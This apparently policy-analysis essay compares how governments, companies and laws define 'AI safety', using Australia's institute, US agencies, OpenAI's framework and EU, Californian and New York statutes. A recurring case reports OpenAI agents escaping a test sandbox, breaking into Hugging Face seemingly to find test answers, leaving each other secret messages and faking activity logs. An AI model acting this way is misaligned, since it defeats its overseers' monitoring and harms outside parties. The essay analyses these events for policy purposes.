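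Most of this work concerned how organisations use AI, so you would expect her institute to study everyday use. CW, who reported on the appointment in *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI*, thought that choosing her over someone from industry or with "real technical expertise" showed what the government wanted. That understates Conroy's technical experience, since she had been chief scientist of a defence research centre for autonomous systems, but she was still a surprising choice for a job whose advertisement focused on frontier AI.

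The institute's first projects didn't closely match her background. In July Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, told a conference in Sydney that the institute was already testing frontier models with technical partners. In *AI Safety Forum*, he also described research on what goes wrong when many AI agents interact, and an alignment project led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Some of the institute's staff had come from the British institute and Google DeepMind, and their experience fits these projects better than the director's does.

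Charlton had chosen to speak mainly about the frontier, which may have made the institute's work look narrower than it was. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) reports that Conroy, at the same conference, outlined plans to address both immediate harms and frontier risks, with attention to the most vulnerable people. That attention to vulnerable people sounds more like her earlier work.

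Conroy did have a written list of duties. The department's advert gave eight, including being accountable for the "delivery of the AISI's outcomes", building relationships with AI developers and advising the government. Australia's AI Safety Institute says its official goals are to test models, support regulators and shape AI development and governance in Australia's interests. She could not decide from these duties and goals whether to examine the biased fraud detector before a model that might help with pathogens, because a list of duties can be as vague as a definition.

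Critics mostly blamed ministers. Henry Fraser, a law researcher, wrote in IDM's *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities* that the government's policies, which included privacy reform and safety at work, fit awkwardly under the label "AI safety". He also wanted the institute to have a clearer remit, more independence, stronger powers and a clearer relationship with a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department. A definition might help settle which policies belong under the label and what the institute's remit is, but it wouldn't give Conroy power over a company or settle her relationship with the prime minister's staff.

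Ministers moved towards a more definite task in November. An OpenAI agent had broken into a government health-data portal in June, but the company didn't tell the government until September, when it wrote to an inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The government now plans a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models. Conroy's institute would carry out the checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

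Under this plan, one body would test and another would punish companies that didn't cooperate. Conroy would get a definite job and a way to make companies let her testers in, neither of which was in her advert. But her staff would still need to know what they were checking for. A company that faces a penalty can reasonably ask whether its model has to pass a test for bias, for hacking or for both. The Australian Computer Society pointed out another gap when it asked how the government would know the testers were capable of the work.

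### Jay Clayton

Jay Clayton, the intelligence director who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, is the clearest example of a leader who uses experience to fill gaps in a mandate. He worked as a Wall Street lawyer, then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and later led federal prosecutors in Manhattan. He has no background in the technology industry, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

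Four days before Trump announced the Force, Clayton told CNBC that "super intelligence is a national security issue". Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he rejected a pause in development and thought existing consumer protection and product liability laws could deal with harm from AI. He promised to promote the AI industry and safety together, as America had done with aviation. He said he had done the same with raising capital and protecting investors at the SEC.

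These comparisons leave out the legal powers that made the older agencies effective. The SEC can take companies to court under laws that Congress passed, and the Force has no comparable power. Clayton's aims also have no ranking. The Federal Aviation Administration had a similar problem until 1996, when, after a crash that killed 110 people, Congress changed its duties so that promoting air travel no longer ranked alongside safety.

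His instructions even let him propose part of the scope. The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton* reports that the Force's 120-day report must advise what responsibility the federal government should have for AI. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* adds that the Force must review how the government learns about breaches and hacks, and suggest better responses under existing powers.

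Clayton's career only partly explains the emphasis on national security. Trump chose an intelligence director to lead the Force and made American leadership its first aim. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* observed that the appointment gave the intelligence agencies a prominent role, which they had reportedly been seeking. A different chair might have talked less about investors, but would probably have faced the same pressure to stay ahead of China.

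Some commentators judged Clayton's job by concerns outside it. Mint's opinion article *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* called his responsibility for threats a "fine starting place". If the Force does nothing about jobs, critics can fault Trump for setting the wrong task, but it would be less fair to say that Clayton failed at a task nobody gave him. They can fairly blame Clayton if the report is late or omits a risk he was told to cover.

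### Chief AI officers

Chief AI officers in US agencies have a more precisely defined job. They oversee their own agency's use of AI, and the White House budget office set many of their duties in memorandum M-24-10, issued in March 2024. The memorandum required agencies to sort their riskier systems into two categories, and a system could belong to both.

"Safety-impacting" AI meant a system whose output produces an action, or is a main basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of any of the following:

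- human life or well-being, which included mental health and harassment as well as injury;
- the climate or environment;
- critical infrastructure, such as power grids;
- strategic assets or resources, including classified information.

"Rights-impacting" AI covered systems that help decide matters such as a person's civil rights or access to important public services. A biased fraud detector that stopped benefits would normally have belonged in this category. The budget office's definition of "safety" largely left out bias, but the office gave the same officer duties for both the safety and rights categories, so the officer could deal with bias without anyone first having to prove that it was a safety problem.

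In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, which merged the two categories into "high-impact" AI. These are systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety.

| | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Category for the fraud detector | Rights-impacting | High-impact |
| General duties | Assess the system's effects, test it, monitor it and keep people in charge | Much the same |
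| Duties to claimants | Tell people about harmful decisions and offer an appeal where practicable | Offer an appeal where appropriate |
| Discrimination | A separate duty to look for it and reduce it | No separate duty, though assessments cover civil rights |
| If the agency doesn't comply | Stop using the system, unless the officer grants a waiver or the agency gets more time | Stop using the system, unless the officer grants a waiver |

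Under the new "high-impact" category, the officer was still responsible for the fraud detector but no longer had a separate duty to look for discrimination. The loss of that duty mattered more to the family whose benefits had stopped than the change of label from "rights-impacting".

Both memoranda do contain definitions, and the officers couldn't work without them. These definitions specify which systems trigger a duty rather than everything that AI safety means, and a lawyer can argue about whether a particular system meets them.

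The officers' job is also easier to specify. An agency can list the AI systems it uses, find out what each one does and stop using any of them. Conroy has to study models that companies haven't released yet, and she can't stop a release. Her minister couldn't simply copy an agency's list, but he could tie a type of system to a test, a deadline and a consequence, as the list does.

### OpenAI's head of preparedness

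OpenAI has come closer to doing this for frontier models. Its head of preparedness leads its work testing models for dangerous capabilities and planning safeguards. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework tracked three areas of risk: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI set a "high" and a "critical" threshold for each.

Under the framework, a model reached the high threshold for biology if it could give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. A model at that level needed adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the critical level also needed them during development. The head of preparedness therefore did not need a theory of AI safety to test whether a model could help with pathogens. The framework did define "severe harm", roughly as thousands of deaths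 or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far more harm than bias in a benefits office causes.

Even with the thresholds, OpenAI's leaders made the final decision, not the head of preparedness. An internal advisory group made recommendations, and a board committee oversaw the leaders. The company also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A head of preparedness could therefore run every test correctly and still be unable to stop the company from releasing the model.

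OpenAI can also rewrite the list. It tracked persuasion as a risk in the first version, from 2023, and dropped it in the 2025 version. Anyone comparing the two can see the change and ask the company to explain it. A change in what a leader privately understands by "safety" would be much harder to notice.

Thresholds can also fail by requiring safeguards too late. OpenAI required most safeguards for models at the high threshold to be in place before release, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped during a test. A leader who did only what the thresholds required could have left testing without most of those safeguards.

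### What to put in writing

A leader can act without an agreed definition of AI safety. Hogarth recruited a team within months, and Conroy's institute was testing models soon after it opened. But they had no protection from complaints that they should have been doing something else. A definition as broad as the British one would have provided very little protection, because it doesn't rank the harms.

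A minister can give a safety leader more protection by stating what triggers each main duty, what the leader must do and by when. Conroy's minister might tell her to test every new frontier model for help with pathogens before its release in Australia, and to send complaints about biased decisions to the Australian Human Rights Commission within a month. She would need access to the models, and the commission would need staff who could examine them. Claimants who thought bias deserved higher priority could then blame the minister, though they could still blame Conroy if she failed to pass on their complaints in time.

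The best case for adding a definition is that no list covers everything. A leader with only a list could ignore a new danger because it wasn't listed, whereas a broad definition would at least give them permission to look. One sentence like the British definition could give that permission, if the minister also set aside some staff time for unlisted harms and made the leader publish the reasons for using it. Conroy could then start work on a new kind of agent failure before anyone had decided whether it belonged under safety or security.

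## Whether attention to catastrophe takes away from present harms

People disagree about what "AI safety" means partly because they think attention to one kind of risk comes at the expense of the other. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The House of Lords thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

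Warnings about extinction might make the public worry less about bias and fraud, or draw researchers or public money away from those subjects. Any of these effects could occur without the others. Researchers have directly tested only the claim about public worry, and the results mostly go against it.

### Five headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

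In the first experiment, people rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so they later asked separately about likelihood over the next ten years and about impact. The table gives the estimated effect of reading the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses (Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 in advance).

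| | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,000 in the US | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | 4,800 in the US |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

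Reading about extinction made people rate AI's ability to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. This reading did not consistently make them take immediate harm less seriously, and in the first experiment they took it slightly more seriously. In June, people in all four groups still rated immediate harm as more likely than existential harm.

The strongest evidence for the distraction claim comes from the May experiment, in which reading about extinction lowered people's ratings of how much immediate harms would matter if they happened by 0.42 points. The effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after the correction, and it did not reappear in June. But half of the May participants were British, and the June experiment did not repeat that half because all its participants were in the United States.

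The experiments are much weaker evidence about governments. A survey respondent can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a minister with time for one bill has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also supplied the headlines, so they could not test whether editors who run more stories about extinction run fewer about wrongly stopped benefits. Officials get their ideas from advisers and lobbyists as well as from newspapers. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

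*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence that attention to catastrophe doesn't distract individuals from present harms, but not as evidence about what institutions fund or regulate. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible. Both could be right, because voters may keep worrying about a harm that is no longer on the government's agenda.

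Campaigners have found a practical reason to talk about both catastrophe and present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for non-profits, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. They think concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, someone who wants the government to prevent extinction may do better by starting with present harms.

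### Two per cent of AI research

In April 2024, Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) estimated that only 2 per cent of AI research concerned safety. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* put the number of safety articles published between 2017 and 2022 at about 30,000. The president's advisory committee repeated the 2 per cent figure a month later.

To get it, analysts at Georgetown wrote a definition, used it to label a sample of articles, and revised it several times. ETO then wrote simple rules for guessing whether an article was about safety, for example from its keywords, and kept the rules whose labels were correct at least 74 per cent of the time. It used these rules to label a larger set of articles, trained a classifier on the results, and ran it on the English-language AI articles in a collection of more than 280 million scholarly works, according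 to ETO's *Documentation*.

ETO deliberately used a broad definition, counting research that focused on making AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few harmful side effects. Papers on removing bias from the fraud detector and on keeping an agent under control would both count. ETO left out most work on privacy, the working conditions of people who label data, and studies of how AI might eventually destabilise governments. It was also less likely to count research on public policy. People with either a broad or a narrow view of safety could therefore complain that something important was missing.

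The 2 per cent includes work on both bias and loss of control, so it can't show whether one has displaced the other. If half the researchers who study bias switched to studying extinction, the figure would stay the same. Prominent research clusters that ETO identified in 2024 included fairness, gender bias, explainable models and data poisoning (corrupting the examples a model learns from), so work on catastrophe doesn't seem to have taken over. If any kind of safety research needs more people, the other 98 per cent of AI research is a more obvious place to find them than another part of safety research.

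Counts of safety articles also vary widely with the method. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, a later update, estimated about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, while Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review kept only 383. Quoting either number without saying what the researchers were looking for would be misleading.

In that update, safety's share of AI research was still about 2 per cent, although the number of safety articles had roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023. In ETO's later country figures, for 2019 to 2024, the 11,829 safety articles with an American author made up 21 per cent of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. When a field grows this fast, research on catastrophe can gain a larger share while research on bias also grows.

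### What testers measure

The advisory committee's figure, that 86 per cent of evaluations measured what a system could do, came from *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They collected the evaluations that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023 and sorted them into three layers.

For misinformation, for example, a capability test measures how often a model produces falsehoods, a human-interaction test measures whether users believe them, and a systemic-impact test might look for damage to public trust in the news. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reported that 85.6 per cent of tests covered capability, 9.1 per cent human interaction and 5.3 per cent systemic impact.

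Capability tests include tests of whether a model repeats stereotypes, so a focus on capability does not mean that fear of catastrophe dominates testing. Weidinger and colleagues found 83 evaluations of harms such as stereotyping and hateful output, about one in six of which dealt with gender and occupation. They found a particular shortage of tests in the category that covers private and hazardous information, which includes instructions for making weapons. So in 2023 bias was one of the better-tested harms, although the tests were narrow.

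A year later, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) used a more systematic search to review over 200 evaluations published up to December 2023. Most still examined a model's output in isolation.

A newer study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), examined 186 reports that AI developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It scored the reporting on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, from 0 for nothing to 3 for a detailed account. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from the method, because the researchers found the outsiders' papers by searching for evaluations of these subjects, while a developer who ignored a subject scored zero.

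Developers' average score for bias fell from 1.5 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.23 two years later, then rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025. The score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 to 0.18 over the same three years. Some quarters had only a few models, so a single quarter's average can mislead, but Reuel and colleagues also found a decline when they compared successive models from the same company. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest.

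This is the best evidence that work on present harms has lost ground, but it doesn't suggest that attention to catastrophe is the cause. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and another called the environment a "touchy subject". Others blamed poor methods and a lack of research staff. The shortage might exist because researchers had moved to work on catastrophic risk, but Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations with testers such as the British institute. Those evaluations covered subjects like biosecurity, so the data can't show whether work on catastrophic risk grew as reporting on bias shrank.

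### Australia's five priorities

Any competition for public money should be easiest to see in a country whose institute has very little funding. According to Henry Fraser's article in IDM, Australia's institute has A$29.9 million over four years, which is about A$7.5 million a year. Fraser thinks this is too little for the range of work the government expects.

In July 2026, six ministers announced a set of "AI safety priorities" in the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*:

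- a legal duty on AI companies to design for safety and deal with potential harm, led by the communications minister;
- consultation on further privacy reform, led by the attorney-general;
- AI safety at work, led by the employment minister;
- consumer law, including shops that use surveillance to set prices and AI agents that buy things, led by an assistant minister whose portfolio includes the Treasury;
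- rules for automated decisions in federal agencies, also led by the attorney-general.

The ministers did not put the AI Safety Institute in charge of any of these, and they described its technical work separately. A lawyer drafting privacy reforms in the attorney-general's department is unlikely to be paid from the institute's A$29.9 million. The two kinds of work could still compete for time in cabinet and Parliament, but the announcement's broad use of "AI safety" did not by itself move any money between them.

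Fraser found the list incoherent, because most of the items were old policies and nobody was clearly responsible for fitting them together. The government had promised the duty on AI companies in late 2024. A royal commission had recommended better regulation of automated decisions in July 2023, after Robodebt, a scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. Such regulation would also cover the biased fraud detector, and people harmed by these systems had already waited three years for it.

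Consumer advocates were happier. In ACCAN's *Communications consumer peak body welcomes AI guardrails to harness benefits, manage risk* (2026), its chief executive, Carol Bennett, called the announcement "a genuinely significant moment for consumers", though she hoped for real enforcement. She and Fraser were judging different things, since a privacy law can help people even if it has little to do with the rest of the list.

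The best Australian case that attention to catastrophe displaces action on present harms concerns rules rather than money. After two and a half years of consultation, the government dropped a plan for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI, which would have created basic duties of fairness, accountability and transparency. It relied on existing laws instead and set up the institute. A critic could say that ministers traded rules that might have protected benefit claimants for an institute to study frontier models.

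Fraser's account suggests that the pursuit of economic growth seems to have drawn attention away from present harms more than fear of extinction did. Tim Ayres replaced Ed Husic, the guardrails' sponsor, as industry minister in May 2025, and the national plan that followed concentrated on investment and building Australia's AI capability. Ministers gave almost no reason for dropping the guardrails, so nobody outside government can be sure why they did it.

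### Three institutes' budgets

The American and British bodies have more money. The 2026 figures for both come from the Associated Press, and the conversion of the Australian budget is approximate.

| Body | Reported budget | Rough annual amount in US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million over four years | $5 million |
| American testing centre | About $10 million a year | $10 million |
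| British AI Security Institute | About eight times the American centre's | $80 million |

The British figure does not include the additional £120 million that ministers promised in October 2026, and readers can't tell from that total whether the money came from another programme. If it was new, work on discrimination may have lost nothing, but if the Treasury took it from a programme on fair algorithms, that programme's budget should show a cut.

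Work on catastrophic risks and work on present harms inevitably compete for some staff time within a single institute, and this matters more in a small one. If each specialist costs A$250,000 a year, including computing and overheads (an invented figure), the Australian institute could employ at most 30 people. Moving three of them to work on systems used in public services would take a tenth of its staff.

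Present harms don't always lose out as a group. When Kyle excluded bias from the British institute's work, he also added the crime team, which deals with another present harm. Work on crime, as well as work on catastrophe, may have displaced the work on bias.

### Data that would settle the question

For public bodies, the most useful record would be yearly figures for staff time and spending on each kind of harm, which the institutes could start publishing now. Researchers could also compare the budgets of equality and data-protection regulators before and after 2023, in countries that founded an AI safety institute and similar countries that didn't. If those budgets fell only where governments had founded institutes, the case for displacement would be much stronger. The comparison would still be imperfect, because a government that worries about AI in general may spend more on both an institute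 and these regulators.

Answering this question for research would require labels on ETO's articles for the kind of harm as well as for safety. Someone could then track individual authors over time to see whether those who publish on loss of control used to publish on fairness or came from elsewhere. Funders' records could also show whether foundations that start programmes on extinction cut their grants for work on discrimination.

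We need a more demanding survey to test whether attention to catastrophe takes public attention away from present harms. People could divide 100 points or an imaginary budget among the risks instead of rating each one separately, and they could do this after weeks of reading rather than after five headlines. An experiment with legislators and officials would be better still, if enough of them agreed to take part.

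## Whether law can fix the scope

A minister can set up an advisory institute without deciding what "AI safety" covers, because the institute can't punish anyone. Legislators who want to fine companies have to be more exact, since a company can argue in court that the law doesn't apply to it. Legislators in the European Union, California and New York have based their rules on narrower terms than "AI safety", such as a type of event or a size of model.

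The European Commission's *Article 3* sets out the EU AI Act's dozens of definitions, which include the "safety component" of a product but not "safety" itself. California's law on frontier models, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "critical safety incident" but not "safety".

### Passing one test and failing another

Legislators who choose a narrower term are still taking a side. Tech Policy Press noted that the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and California's SB 1047 reflected different sides. The *Blueprint* aimed to keep risks such as discrimination below an acceptable level in normal use. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, focused on catastrophes, partly because malicious people might use a model in ways most users never would.

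A system could therefore pass one test and fail the other. The biased fraud detector would fail the *Blueprint*'s test because it discriminates in normal use, but SB 1047 would have provided no grounds to object to it. A chatbot might treat every group of users equally and do well in audits of everyday use, yet explain how to make a pathogen to someone who bypasses its safeguards.

"Pass" is a loose word here. SB 1047 would not have applied to the fraud detector, which is different from certifying it as safe. The *Blueprint* was guidance without penalties, so nobody could fail it in a legal sense. But if SB 1047 had become law, a welfare office could have truthfully told claimants that its detector didn't break the state's AI safety law, which would not have helped them.

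### Acceptable risk, incidents and hazards

Standards bodies do define safety itself. In a 1999 guide for standards writers, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defined it as "freedom from unacceptable risk". In 2014 they changed this to freedom from risk that is "not tolerable". Habli's definition applies the older version to AI.

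The definition works for a circular saw because a separate standard can specify how the guard must cover the blade. Nobody has agreed on comparable limits for a frontier model. If a law only required companies to report unacceptable risks, each company could decide what was acceptable.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, instead defined two kinds of event in 2024, AI incidents and AI hazards. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates human rights or some other legal rights, or harms property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

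The OECD set no minimum number of victims, so one family losing its benefits through unlawful discrimination could count as an incident. Governments can also use the hazard category to record near misses, as air-safety investigators do. But these definitions are not legally binding.

### Systemic risk and the AI Office

EU legislators set a higher bar. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

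- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough. So is unlawful discrimination, which means that the fraud detector could cause a serious incident without physically hurting anyone.

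The Act's other main term, systemic risk, applies to general-purpose models. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model.

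High-impact capabilities would be hard to judge case by case, so Article 51 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or individual calculations. Recital 110, an explanatory passage in the Act, gives examples of systemic risk that range from major accidents to "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". EU legislators therefore took something close to the all-harms view, but only for the most capable models. Other parts of the Act deal with narrow systems such as the fraud detector.

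Once a model falls into this category, its provider must evaluate it, reduce the systemic risks, protect it from attack and report serious incidents. The AI Office enforces these duties as part of the European Commission, and the Act's references to the Office legally mean the Commission. The Commission can demand documents, test the model itself, and require the provider to fix the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

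The Institute for Law & AI points out that a statute's definitions limit an agency's authority as well as the law's reach. Suppose a company trains a model with 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The Commission can't require the extra safety work unless it establishes that the model belongs in the category, and the company can contest that. The British institute doesn't face this obstacle, because it tests whatever models companies agree to hand over. A missing definition would hamper the AI Office far more than the British institute.

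### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's legislators set a much higher bar than the EU's. Under SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm in a single incident. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

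- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

California's law leaves out risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere. It also applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would normally fall under the EU's strictest rules for models but would not count as a frontier model in California.

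Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
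- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

These definitions were a compromise. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists changes that legislators made to satisfy opponents. They restricted some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", which may be why loss of control alone does not qualify. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

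Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two laws use the same computing threshold for a frontier model and the same revenue threshold for a large developer, which in California is $500 million a year. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* lists incidents that closely match California's. As in California, loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

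New York gives companies 72 hours to report most incidents. Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will also be able to write rules. That could make the law easier to adapt, though the office will have to stay within the legislators' definitions.

### Applying the definitions to the Hugging Face break-in

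OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, apparently looking for the answers to their hacking test. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No injuries were reported.

| Definition | Does the break-in meet it? | Why |
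|---|---|---|
| Safety (ISO/IEC) | Depends on who sets the limit | No agreed level of acceptable risk for such a test |
| AI incident (OECD) | Probably | An intrusion arguably harms property, and no minimum applies |
| AI hazard (OECD) | Yes, if the harm was too slight for an incident | Similar agents could plausibly do real damage |
| Serious incident (EU) | Probably not | No death, irreversible disruption or reported damage on a serious scale |
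| Systemic risk (EU) | Arguable | It points to a wider risk, but one of the models was unreleased |
| Catastrophic risk (California) | Arguable | The conduct fits, but the risk must involve over 50 victims or $1 billion |
| Critical safety incident (California) | No, according to the state | No injury or catastrophe; deception is a closer call |
| Critical safety incident (New York) | Not yet in force | Much the same obstacles as in California |

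The EU result depends partly on which model was responsible. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development that are not yet on the market. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI had not released one of the two models, and OpenAI later said an internal research model did most of the hacking. OpenAI could argue that this model was outside the Act. The Commission could reply that, according to Recital 110, systemic risks can arise at any point in a model's life. But a recital only helps people interpret the Act's articles and can't override them.

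A deputy director of California's emergency office said at a hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. He was plainly right about the three kinds of incident that require actual harm.

The fourth kind, deception, is harder to dismiss. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes this exclusion too broadly when it says that the law expressly excludes the type of evaluation OpenAI was running.

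The case would then depend on whether the faked logs showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". Someone who fears loss of control would say that agents able to break into another company and hide their tracks obviously increase that risk. An official using the same legal definition could answer that five datasets fall far short of a billion dollars in damage.

People might disagree about whether OpenAI had lost control. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the phrase "loss of human control". She thought people were mistaking a faulty reward for autonomy, when OpenAI had given the models both the task and the access to carry it out. Legislators had narrowed the argument about "safety" to one about "control", but SB 53 doesn't define loss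 of control, so OpenAI could have tried Khlaaf's argument if someone had been injured.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both Californian bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He was defending his own bill while running for Congress, and no court will test his claim. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, which might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's testing whether or not the break-in met the bill's definitions. OpenAI now wants a tougher SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

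### A lawsuit under older laws

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in and other incidents, without relying on the new definitions. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Bonta claims that OpenAI broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by misleading people about the safety of its testing. He also claims that the testing was a public nuisance, which under Californian law must affect a community or a considerable number of people.

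Bonta's office called the break-in "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. The company replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

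In Garcia and Tursman's handbook on legal definitions of AI for Aspen Digital, Garcia argues that legislators sometimes don't need to define AI at all. Discrimination, unsafe products and deceptive practices are older than the technology, and a law against deception still works after the models change.

But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and part of Bonta's case depends on what OpenAI told the public. A company that openly admitted its tests were risky might have the same accident and be harder to sue for deception. General laws, such as public nuisance law, are also little help to a director planning an institute's work, including which models to test.

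### A model clause

A national institute's mandate could combine parts of these laws. The numbers in the following clause are only examples. The founding law would separately set the institute's budget and name the minister it answers to.

> 1. **Hazards.** The institute must test general-purpose AI models for (a) help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; (b) the ability to attack computer systems; and (c) actions outside the limits set by the developer or user, even if no one is harmed. It must spend a fifth of its staff time testing systems used in public services for unlawful discrimination.
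> 2. **Exclusions.** The institute must not judge lawful political speech or decide individual complaints. It must pass complaints to the responsible regulator within 14 days.
> 3. **Powers.** The institute may require a developer to give it access to any model, released or unreleased, within 14 days. A developer must report within 72 hours any unauthorised attack by its model on a computer system, and any escape from a test environment. The institute may ask a court to stop a test or a release.
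> 4. **Measure of success.** Each year an independent auditor must publish how many of that year's serious events the institute had warned about, how many of its warnings developers acted on, and how many of its warnings proved groundless.
> 5. **Review.** The minister must review this clause every year. The list of hazards lapses after three years unless Parliament renews it. Between reviews, the institute may add a hazard for six months if it publishes its reasons.

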